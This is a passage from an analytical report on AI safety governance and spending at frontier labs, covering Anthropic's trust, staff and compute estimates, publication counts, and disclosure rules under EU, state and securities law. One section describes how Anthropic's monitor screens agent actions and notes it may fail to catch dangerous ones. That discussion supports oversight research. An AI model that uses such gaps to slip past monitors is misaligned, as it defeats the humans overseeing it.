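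Fried was speaking in June 2026, before Anthropic published its filing, and the people who can overrule the trust seem to have changed since. Critics used to worry that Amazon and Google would vote together to abolish it. After the listing, both hold Class N shares, which carry almost no votes. According to thezvi, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees agree. Employees get votes through Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, so the employees with the most votes have given up much of their own claim to the profits.

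For safety, this is probably better than letting suppliers or hedge funds decide. Anthropic's founders and employees mostly joined because they took the risks of AI seriously. But they also spend their working lives at the company, compete with its rivals and believe in its strategy. According to Head Topics, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University made a similar point about Silicon Valley. She said its leaders sincerely believe their work benefits humanity, and a person surrounded by that belief may not ask the right questions about how to measure the benefit.

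### What Anthropic told investors

The registration statement warns buyers of Anthropic's shares that the company might put its mission before their returns. Its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests" (The Straits Times), and Anthropic might delay or abandon business opportunities (NDTV Profit). UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* lists further warnings that the structure could make it harder to merge with another company or remove directors, and that the trust and the founders may have different interests from other shareholders. The founders' share of the vote also stays the same no matter how many shares Anthropic issues or the founders sell.

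Companies list risks like these partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings aren't evidence that Anthropic will sacrifice profits. But they make it harder for a shareholder to complain later that a large safety budget came as a surprise. They are no more helpful to a public investor who thinks Anthropic spends too little on safety than to one who thinks it spends too much.

The founders and trustees have very different amounts of money at stake. Dario Amodei had about 245 million shares at the end of September, and the other six founders had nearly as many each, according to Financial Express. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, which made Amodei's shares worth about $21.8 billion. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but if a long delay cut the share price by 10 percent, Amodei would still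 lose around $440 million from the fifth he plans to keep. A trustee could judge the delay on its merits because they would have no money to lose.

Having nothing to lose can also make people careless, which Fried thinks happened at Ben & Jerry's. The designers of Anthropic's trust accepted this risk deliberately. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic with companies including the New York Times, where a family trust also elects most of the board. But that family owns shares, so it suffers if the newspaper does badly.

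### The people who would have to ask

A trustee or director needs to know a lot about AI research to judge whether a safety budget is too small. In mid-2026, Kingston counted three trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads the think tank CNAS; and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. He thought they represented foreign policy and economic disruption well, but not the risk that people lose control of AI systems. thezvi similarly calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

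Anthropic says the trust is meant to have five members and include people with expertise in AI safety, so later appointments could add that expertise. Trustees don't need to be researchers. Bernanke has more experience than almost anyone of supervising institutions whose failure would hurt everybody else, and he could hire technical advisers. But advisers mostly answer the questions trustees ask, and a specialist trustee would be more likely to ask unprompted why interpretability research had received fewer chips than the year before.

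Anthropic's board also has its own safety and risk committee. The Standard names its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected Narasimhan, and loops infers by elimination that it elected Liddell too. Narasimhan's company has to test its products for years before it can sell them, which may have prepared him better for this job than a career in software would have. As directors, he and Liddell can ask for internal figures that the trustees have no obvious right to see.

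### Seeing, ordering and stopping

An outside body can influence a company's safety spending by finding out how much it spends, by ordering a change, or by stopping a product until the company has done more safety work.

| | OpenAI's Foundation and its committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| See how much the company spends on safety | The committee's chair receives the safety information that goes to the company's board | Through the directors it elects |
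| Order more spending | The committee can require safeguards for a model; the Foundation can replace the directors | Only by persuading or replacing directors |
| Stop a release | Yes, through the committee | Only if its directors win a board vote |
| Remove the chief executive | Through the directors it appoints | Only if its directors win a board vote |
| Main obstacle | Nearly the same people sit on both boards, and staff can leave | The founders have a say over the seventh seat, and can overrule the trust with the employees |

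OpenAI's Foundation has greater formal powers than Anthropic's trust. It appoints the whole board, can halt a release directly, and doesn't have to weigh shareholders' losses when it does. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the people they oversee, because they don't sit on the company's board and, unlike OpenAI's directors, don't owe their positions to a board that the chief executive selected.

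Neither arrangement guarantees that anyone sees a figure for safety spending. The safety information Kolter receives may cover test results and planned safeguards but not how many chips each team got. According to loops, Anthropic has to notify its trust before certain major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the sale of a majority of its shares. Cutting the alignment team's compute in half isn't comparable to either of these. Directors at both companies can ask for the figure, but they may not think to do so.

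Defenders of both structures can point to decisions that sacrificed some competitive advantage for safety. In a reply to a critic, reproduced by thezvi, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, probably giving up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic also delayed its next training run in November. But the founders supported these decisions, so an ordinary company with the same founders might have made them too. A dispute that the founders wanted to win would test whether the trust makes a difference, and Fried pointed out in June that no such test had happened yet.

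Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point. According to Head Topics, he compares its position to that of Twitter's directors in 2022, who had to choose between resisting Musk and selling him the company at a high price. Had Twitter been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have been required to consider more than the price, but they would still have had to decide how to weigh the other considerations. Anthropic's directors have to make the same judgement about safety, with no agreed way to measure it.

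Gioino reports that only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever given guardians of this kind the power to override investors in a for-profit business. Sutskever and Mira Murati both left OpenAI to start their own companies, and neither adopted such a structure. They may have concluded from the events of November 2023 that it doesn't work, or investors may have refused to fund a company that had it.

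Both companies could improve their arrangements at little expense and without giving anyone new power over the budget. OpenAI could send the committee's chair a monthly record of the compute that each safety team requested and received, and Anthropic could do the same for its trustees. The Foundation and the trust already have the power to choose directors, and they would use it better if they knew what those directors had approved, though executives might reasonably worry about leaks.

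## Figures on safety staff, compute and publications

No AI company publishes what its safety teams asked for and received. Outsiders have only a count of safety staff from public profiles, one company's estimate of its safety compute for a single week, and an analysis of what companies publish. Safety's share is below 10% in both the staff and compute figures, but these are shares of different totals. Readers can't use any of the three sources to rank companies by safety spending.

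### Counting staff from public profiles

Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, asked the leading AI companies for figures on their staff. They declined, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, March 2026) reports that Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4 percent of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

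Glass.ai's software searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. According to Mint, which reprinted the column, the firm defined safety fairly broadly, to include aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from driving users into psychosis.

Glass.ai also tried to err on the generous side. It considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Some of these people aren't employees, so including them makes the percentage too high. But researchers are easy to miss if they have no public profile or their profile doesn't mention safety, and AI companies give many of their staff the same vague title. Olson accepts that the count probably misses some people.

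OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but declined to give better ones. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI didn't respond.

Anthropic's complaint has some outside support. Four months earlier, CBS News had reported that the company had about 60 research teams working on threats, safeguards and economic effects. If Glass.ai had found everyone, those teams would have averaged two people each. Economists wouldn't count as safety staff, and some people may belong to several teams, but two per team is still suspiciously few.

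Even a large error would leave safety staff in a minority. If Glass.ai found only half of them, the true share would be 6.8 percent, and if it found only a quarter, nearly 14 percent. Safety staff would make up a third of the workforce only if Glass.ai had missed about nine out of ten.

The choice of total affects the safety share about as much as the missing people do. The 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If half of them do technical work, and that half includes nearly all the safety staff, then safety staff make up close to 7 percent of technical staff, even before adding the missing people to the count.

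Olson argues that companies get a great deal of attention for projects they put few people on. She points out that one person wrote most of Anthropic's "constitution", an 84-page set of moral guidelines for Claude, and that about a dozen people did most of Google DeepMind's work on protein folding, which earned its chief executive a Nobel Prize. These examples also show that a small team can achieve a lot, which is a reason not to judge a safety programme by its size alone.

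The count is also out of date. Anthropic began moving product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work the month after Olson's column appeared. It eventually moved about 150, more than the total number of people Glass.ai had found working on safety at Anthropic.

### One week of research compute

Of the four companies, only Anthropic has a published estimate of how much of its research compute goes to safety. About 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

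The 6 percent figure covers alignment, interpretability and evaluations but leaves out work that helps safety and capability equally. If such work took another 3 percent of research compute, for example, counting it would raise the figure to 9 percent. Dean and Larsen's stricter rule excludes anything that also advances capability and would probably put the figure below 6 percent. Whichever rule is used, a share of compute understates safety research that relies mainly on people.

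Readers cannot easily tell how typical the week was. Suppose a company's safety teams use 5 percent of research compute in an ordinary week and 12 percent in the two weeks before each launch, when they test the new model. With six launches a year, the yearly average is 6.6 percent, but any single week would show either 5 or 12 percent. A large training run can lower the share while it lasts, because it adds to the compute used for capability research. Anthropic chose which week to report, though it could presumably have found a higher figure than 6 percent if it had wanted to impress people.

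#### The 12 percent

News reports disagree about what a second Anthropic figure for the same week, 12 percent, measures. A Reuters report published by KSL gives it as the share of research carried out by AI that was devoted to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead gives it as the share of all research compute used by AI-driven research. EconoTimes has probably misread the figure, because Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also treats it as a safety share, and Bloomberg's range of 6 to 12 percent for safety is consistent with that.

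If the 12 percent is a safety share, it tells us something about the rest of the research. Let *a* be the fraction of research compute that AI-driven work used, and *r* the safety share of everything else. Then

$$0.12\,a + r\,(1-a) = 0.06$$

If AI-driven work used 20 percent of research compute, the safety share of the rest was 4.5 percent, falling to 2 percent if AI-driven work used 40 percent. AI-driven work can't have used more than half, because the safety work within it would then have been enough to push the overall safety share above 6 percent. These figures assume that Anthropic measured both shares in the same way and counted AI-driven work within the total.

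The safety share may therefore grow as AI takes over more of the research. But safety teams may just have handed their tests to agents sooner than other teams, in which case the difference will shrink as the others catch up.

#### What the monitors do

Anthropic published some oversight figures alongside its compute estimate. An automatic monitor checks each action by its research and engineering agents before the agent carries it out. In August 2026 the agents made more than a billion decisions, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Another system reviews finished work. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people review about 50 of the most serious, according to IT之家.

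If a reviewer spends two hours on each of those 50 transcripts, the reviews take 100 hours a week, which is less than the work of three full-time employees. This work would add little to a headcount, although checking a billion decisions must use a fair amount of compute.

The block rate of one in 47,000 is hard to interpret as a measure of safety. It could be low because the agents rarely tried anything dangerous, or because the monitor often failed to notice when they did. To tell these apart, Anthropic would have to plant dangerous actions and publish how many the monitor caught.

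### From research compute to the whole bill

Anthropic's S-1 shows how much the company spends on compute in total, but not how much of that goes to safety. Gan concludes from the accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73 percent for everything else. It is tempting to combine this with Anthropic's estimate. If all of the 73 percent were research, safety would have had

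$$0.06 \times 0.73 = 0.044$$

or 4.4 percent of all compute.

But some of the 73 percent went to free users and to Anthropic's own staff using Claude for ordinary office work. Tom's Hardware estimates that leaving out free users lowers the figure to about 66 percent. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the remainder was office work. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that office work used 16 percent of all compute.

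| Research as a share of all compute | Safety's share of all compute | Value in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 73% (everything except paying customers) | 4.4% | $390 million |
| 66% (free users also excluded) | 4.0% | $360 million |
| 50% (office use also excluded, assumed) | 3.0% | $270 million |

These rows exclude the filters and monitors that run alongside the product. If those used 5 percent of the compute for paying customers, as in the 1,000-unit example, they would add about 1.3 percentage points to each row.

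The two figures also come from different periods. Anthropic measured its safety share in July, while the S-1 figures used here end in June, and the company's spending was changing quickly. The research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic* gives a compute and infrastructure bill of $9.86 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than for the whole first half. The split between customers and research may have changed just as much. Gan gives a range of 27 to 38 percent for the largest share of compute that paying customers could have used. If they used 38 percent, safety would have had at most 3.7 percent of all compute, not counting customer filters.

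Combining the figures also mixes spending with use, because the S-1 records what Anthropic paid and the July estimate covers the compute its teams used. Compute rented at short notice costs more, and according to Sacra, Anthropic attributed most of the fall in its third-quarter margin to $5 billion of such compute. If customers' requests ran mainly on the more expensive chips and safety experiments on the cheaper ones, safety's share of spending would be lower than its share of chip time.

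The 4.4 percent figure is therefore only a rough estimate. It is probably a little too high for safety research alone, because research used less than the full 73 percent. It could be too high or too low for all safety spending on compute.

The calculation is at least useful for comparing spending on chips with spending on staff. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $11.56 billion, or $2.08 per dollar of compute, which implies that it spent about $430 million a week on compute. In the third quarter, it spent about $750 million a week. If safety took 4.4 percent of compute in the July week, that share cost between $19 million and $33 million. At $1 million a year each, the 119 people Glass.ai found at Anthropic would have cost $2.3 million that week. Even with four times as many people, and at the lower estimate for compute, Anthropic would have spent about twice as much on chips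 for safety as on staff. Comparing companies by safety headcount could therefore leave out most of their safety spending.

Anthropic's figure can also be used to check the assumptions in models of safety spending. Gan's starting split gives safety about 9 percent of research compute, and Anthropic's estimate is a third lower. Bengio and colleagues asked for a third of research budgets, which is more than five times Anthropic's share, but their proposal also covered work on ethical use and applied to whole budgets, not just compute.

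There is no comparable figure for OpenAI. The 1 to 2 percent that Kahn reported for its former Superalignment team was part of a possible schedule, and the 5 to 10 percent that the company said it moved to safety in 2026 is a change from an unknown starting point.

### What companies publish

Publications are easier to count than chips because companies put them online. In January 2026 Lennart Finke published *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, which compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He checked whether their publications matched the ranking he thought most people in AI safety would accept, with Anthropic first and the other two about level.

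Finke's program collected the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a Google language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how its share of safety work changed over time.

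The results didn't match the companies' reputations. Anthropic's share of safety publications fell sharply over the years, while OpenAI's rose. DeepMind's also rose slightly, though much of its output concerned applications and experimental capabilities. Finke concluded that someone judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

The samples are too small to support much more than that. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so one post can change a year's share by 17 percentage points. Fitting a smooth curve helps, because each year's estimate then also uses data from neighbouring years, but Finke notes that the companies' confidence intervals still overlap or nearly do.

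Rounding adds another error. If the language model gives a post a 45 percent chance of being about safety, the post counts as zero, while one at 55 percent counts in full. Ten posts at 45 percent would add nothing to the safety total, though by the model's estimate four or five of them were probably about safety. The error matters most for work that serves both safety and other purposes, and a title alone often doesn't reveal the purpose.

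A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that the data also left out many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate alignment website that Finke's program hadn't searched. Finke agreed to add them in a second version. They would raise Anthropic's share, and could explain some of the fall if the company has gradually moved its safety writing to that site.

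The index of DeepMind's papers includes a lot of scientific work that is unrelated to its Gemini models and that it can publish freely. This makes safety look like a smaller share of its output than it would at a company that only builds language models. Finke thought DeepMind's figure was closer than the others to the true share of researchers' time spent on safety, because an index of papers is more complete than a company blog. That may be right for DeepMind as a whole, but the science papers make the figure less reliable for the part that builds frontier models.

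#### Why publishing differs from spending

A more basic problem is that companies publish some kinds of research much more readily than others. Let *s* be safety's true share of research projects. If a company publishes a fraction *p*<sub>s</sub> of its safety projects and *p*<sub>c</sub> of the rest, safety's share of its publications is

$$q = \frac{s\,p_s}{s\,p_s + (1-s)\,p_c}$$

Suppose safety makes up 6 percent of a company's projects, and the company publishes half of its safety work but only 2 percent of everything else, to keep its methods from rivals. Safety then makes up about 61 percent of its publications, about ten times its share of projects.

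Now suppose the company starts promoting its products and publishes 5 percent of its non-safety work. The safety share of publications drops from 61 to 39 percent, though no researcher has changed jobs. If the company also doubled safety to 12 percent of its projects, the safety share of publications would still fall, to 58 percent.

Finke considered this explanation for Anthropic's decline, and thought the company might have become more vocal about products such as Claude Code, its programming tool. When a commenter argued that only private data could settle the question, he replied that he would have expected successful capability research to be published after about six months. If the commenter is right that companies rarely share such research, *p*<sub>c</sub> is small and a company's publicity plans can change it by a large factor. Even a strong trend in publications would then be weak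 evidence of a trend in spending.

Publications show that a company has done some safety work and let others read it, which a compute share can't show. Publishing a safety method lets other companies use it, so it can protect more than one company's users. Counting publications is a reasonable way to compare what companies contribute to public knowledge about safety, but it doesn't measure their safety budgets.

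### Two indexes of company practices

Finke describes the AI Safety Index as a "much better version" of his own comparison. In the index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, grades companies on their safety practices. A grade can reflect conduct that has little to do with money, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release, so readers can't convert it into a number of chips or researchers. A company could earn the same grade as one that spent ten times as much, perhaps because it has better procedures.

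A transparency index run by Stanford researchers gives a developer one point for each item it discloses well enough. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* starts with 18 questions about training data, on which Anthropic earned 3 points. The company described how it acquires data, named its web crawler, and told users how it uses their conversations. To most of the other questions, it replied that the information was proprietary.

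Some of these questions cover the people a company pays to produce and judge training data, though none are about safety budgets. Anthropic told Stanford that it hires workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". At least part of this is safety work, which Glass.ai's count of staff would mostly miss. To earn the point, a company had to state the workers' pay, the countries where at least a quarter of them live, and the protections they have. Anthropic described the protections but not the pay, so it got no point.

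The missing information could involve a fair amount of money. Stanford's example of a good answer includes pay of $20 an hour. At that rate, 1,000 full-time workers would cost about $40 million a year without appearing on any list of employees. It is unknown how many people Anthropic hires this way or how much of their time goes to safety.

Stanford's questions are also a useful model for asking about safety spending, because they specify how precise an answer must be. A developer can report the size of its training data to one significant figure and the mix of languages as percentages. Anthropic refused to give even that much detail about its data, citing competition, but later volunteered that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. Perhaps it thinks a percentage of an undisclosed total reveals little. It may also expect to benefit from publishing the safety figure, whereas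 a company with a lower figure would expect to benefit less.

Olson mentions a Stanford study from late 2025 that suggested AI companies had become more secretive. If that continues, outsiders may have to rely more on figures that companies choose to release.

### Which comparisons the figures allow

| Measure | Date | Figure | Source | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at four companies | March 2026 | 373 of more than 11,000 (3.4%) | Glass.ai, in Olson | Public profiles hide what many staff do |
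| Safety staff at Anthropic | March 2026 | 119 | Glass.ai, in Mint | Anthropic disputes it but gives no number |
| Safety's share of Anthropic's research compute | 13–20 July 2026 | About 6% | Anthropic | One week, sorted by the company itself |
| Safety's share of compute for AI-driven research at Anthropic | 13–20 July 2026 | About 12% | Reuters | News reports disagree about its meaning |
| Paying customers' share of Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2026 | At most 27% | Gan, from the S-1 | The rest isn't all research |
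| Safety research's share of all compute at Anthropic | Mixed | Roughly 3 to 4.4% | Calculated from the figures above | Combines different periods, and money with use |
| Safety's share of publications | 2016–2025 | Falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind | *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* | Companies rarely publish their best capability research |

Only Anthropic has published a compute figure, so companies can't be compared on this measure. It would be unfair to rank Anthropic below a rival that has published nothing, but that rival doesn't necessarily spend less.

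Glass.ai's count comes closest to a fair comparison because it used one method for all four companies. It found 119 safety staff at Anthropic and 254 at the other three combined. If Anthropic employed 2,500 of the four companies' 11,000 staff at the time, its safety share was 4.8 percent, against 3.0 percent for the others together. The two shares would be equal if Anthropic employed about 3,500. Even with exact staff totals, the comparison would be fair only if Glass.ai missed about the same fraction of safety staff at each company. It would miss a larger fraction at a company that calls nearly everyone a "member of technical staff" than at one with descriptive job titles.

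The 3.4 percent figure for safety staff is a share of all employees at four companies, including people who never run experiments, while the 6 percent figure for compute covers only research at one of them. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that safety teams have more chips per person than other teams.

Anthropic's 6 percent will be most useful for comparison with the company's later figures, which it says it will publish regularly. If Anthropic always leaves out the same kinds of dual-purpose work, a rise from 6 to 10 percent would still probably mean that safety's share had grown. Readers would need to know that the categories hadn't changed, and an average over several months would be more useful than another single week. The next figures could show whether safety's share of computing power rose after Anthropic began moving more than 100 employees to safety projects in November.

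## What laws, accords and stock market filings make companies disclose

Anthropic published its 6 percent figure voluntarily, and no rival has to match it. Neither the EU's code of practice nor the laws of California and New York require a company to publish a safety budget, and the White House accord of September 2026 sets no amount. These rules mostly require companies to describe how they manage risks. Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors but lets them report research costs as a single total.

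### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable general-purpose models, such as large-scale cyberattacks or a loss of human control. A company can show that it complies by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way.

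The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) comes closer to regulating safety budgets than the American rules do. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for systemic risks at every level, from the board to the teams that do the work. Management must also ensure that the people responsible have appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. Teams that test models need enough compute to run long tests and repeat them.

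The chapter doesn't define "appropriate" as an amount. At the company with 600 units of research compute, the chief executive could call 12 units for alignment research appropriate while the head of safety called it far too little. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, would find it much easier to prove a shortage if a company skipped a required test because the team had no chips than if it ran only a small programme of long-term research.

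Companies that sign the code send the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. They have to publish summaries of these only if doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out commercially sensitive details. The Commission can also request further documents, which could include records of how much compute a safety team received, so it could learn an American company's safety budget even though the company's shareholders could not.

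The Commission could begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If a company answers a request with false or misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine in 2026 is about $138 million. In 2027 the maximum will be at least $1 billion because the company's revenue has grown so quickly.

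### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry out its procedures. A company could meet this requirement by naming a responsible executive and a committee, without mentioning how many researchers or chips they have.

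The law even gives companies a reason to leave such numbers out. If a company wrote that its safety teams would always receive at least 5 percent of research compute, the state could fine it when the share fell to 4 percent, whereas promising "adequate resources" would carry almost no risk. Stelling and colleagues found so much discretionary language in existing frameworks that they suggest treating the frameworks as tools for companies' own use rather than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

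Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode considers the compliance framework weaker and objects that it has no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally. thezvi reports that Dario Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Under this arrangement, California probably can't fine Anthropic for missing a goal that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

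SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. This rule applies to statements outside the framework too, so it could cover a claim about safety spending in a blog post or an interview. Suppose a company announces that it devotes 10 percent of its research compute to preventing catastrophes, and the state's attorney general finds that alignment research gets 2 percent. The company could reply that its figure included dangerous-capability tests and safety training, as in the 1,000-unit example. It might well win, because the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

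Even if Anthropic lost, it would pay at most $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A finding that it had lied about safety would probably hurt it far more than the fine, because some customers and researchers choose Anthropic for its reputation.

The public can read the frameworks, though companies may remove trade secrets if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. Companies also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. When a company makes a significant change to its framework, it has to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. This requirement partly addresses a problem raised by Stelling and colleagues, who found that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a revision was sensible or weakened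 the framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the California law, but it also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first false statement or missing report and up to $3 million for later ones. Financial regulators are used to asking companies for detailed accounts, so the new office may take more interest in the resources companies devote to safety than an emergency agency would, but the law sets no minimum share for it to enforce.

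Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. The auditors could be the first outsiders to regularly see internal records of safety resources. But an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework will have no reason to count the chips used for safety work unless the framework mentions them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on what his administration calls "Super Intelligence". The accord is 308 words long, according to the Associated Press. The companies agreed to follow safety protocols and to set up internal teams to monitor their own progress, but the accord doesn't specify how large those teams must be. It also covers an outside auditor and a board committee.

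The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for ignoring it. The White House didn't directly answer the Associated Press's questions about how it would monitor the companies. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the research institute AI Now and a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, said the new accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that were in the voluntary commitments companies made under President Biden. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

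The accord could still have some effect, because a board committee on safety can ask executives for figures that the full board never thought to request. Public promises can also create legal risk, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a company told customers that an outside auditor had checked its safety work when none had, the FTC would have a case even without the accord. After the signing, the FTC said it had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible dangers to consumers.

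### What investors have to be told

When a company sells shares to the public, its registration statement must not misstate a fact that is important to investors, or omit one that the law requires or that readers need in order not to be misled. Under US case law, a fact is important, or "material", if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the overall picture. Buyers who lose money because of such a misstatement or omission can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

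The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews these filings but doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Investors' main protection against a false safety claim is therefore the threat of a lawsuit.

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If a false statement in the S-1 came to light and pushed the shares 10 percent below that price, buyers in the offering could claim up to about $8 billion. Anthropic could reduce that amount by showing that the shares fell for other reasons.

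| Source of the duty | Who receives the information | What can follow from a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | The AI Office; the public gets summaries | A fine of up to 3% of yearly revenue, or €15 million if higher |
| California's SB 53 | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The public and a new state office | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
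| White House accord | Not specified | Nothing under the accord itself |
| US securities law | Investors and the SEC | Damages for investors' losses; prosecution for wilful fraud |

#### One line for research

Securities law does much less when a company says nothing. US accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development costs for each period, but not how much of that went to safety. According to Tom's Hardware, research and development is one of three main costs in Anthropic's accounts, so the costs of an alignment experiment and a trial run for the next model appear on the same line.

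Wang and Soni (2026) reviewed a draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September for *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. In the draft, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and said that it had to divide limited funds among compute, staff and safety. It also told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. It didn't disclose how much it spent on safety research, though it had published the 6 percent figure for one week that month. An investor would find it hard to sue over the term "resource-intensive" because it could describe almost any amount of spending.

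The public S-1 followed in October, and 93 of its 335 pages list risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. An investor who takes this warning seriously would want to know how much the company spends on those measures, because a list of dangers doesn't help readers judge how hard the company is trying to prevent them.

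Whether safety spending is material depends partly on what it is compared with. The highest estimate given earlier for Anthropic's spending on safety research compute, $390 million for the first half of 2026, is about 2 percent of its revenue, which an accountant might consider too little to mention. But its operating loss for that period was $693 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so without that spending the loss would have been less than half as large. A court would also consider how much Anthropic's reputation for safety matters to its business.

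Two accounting rules could reveal a little more. Since 2024, listed companies have had to disclose significant expenses that they regularly report to whoever allocates resources, usually the chief executive, and include in the profit figure that person uses. If Amodei regularly received a large safety total as part of such a figure, Anthropic might have to publish it. A company that never calculates a total has nothing to publish, which gives executives another reason not to have a safety budget line. The second rule, for financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, requires companies to show how much of each main expense went to staff. This should help outsiders estimate researchers' pay more accurately, but it won't separate safety researchers from the others.

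Since its listing, Anthropic has also had to publish quarterly and annual reports, and people who trade its shares can sue over its executives' public statements. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". An investor who sued over this promise would have to show that Amodei knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. US courts also tend to dismiss claims about statements too vague for an investor to rely on. A false percentage would be easier to challenge than a false promise to be careful, so securities law, like SB 53, gives companies a reason to avoid numbers.

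Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI has filed confidentially with the SEC and has postponed its listing until 2027. A company must publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and published its S-1 almost five months later. OpenAI's accounts could stay private for some time, and when they are published they will probably show research costs as one total too.

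### The case for compulsory figures

According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic told investors that it expected the market to reward companies for building safe AI. Investors and customers can reward safety spending only if they know about it, so Anthropic's expectation is a reason to require all companies to disclose how much they spend on safety. A common rule would also mean that no company had to reveal its plans alone.

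Some economists would argue that companies don't need to be forced to disclose, because the public should be able to infer a low figure from silence. Suppose five companies have safety shares of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent, and the public assumes that any silent company has the average of 6. The companies with 8 and 10 percent gain by publishing their shares. That lowers the average of the silent companies to 4, so the company with 6 percent publishes too. The company with 4 percent follows for the same reason, and everyone can guess that the last company has a low share.

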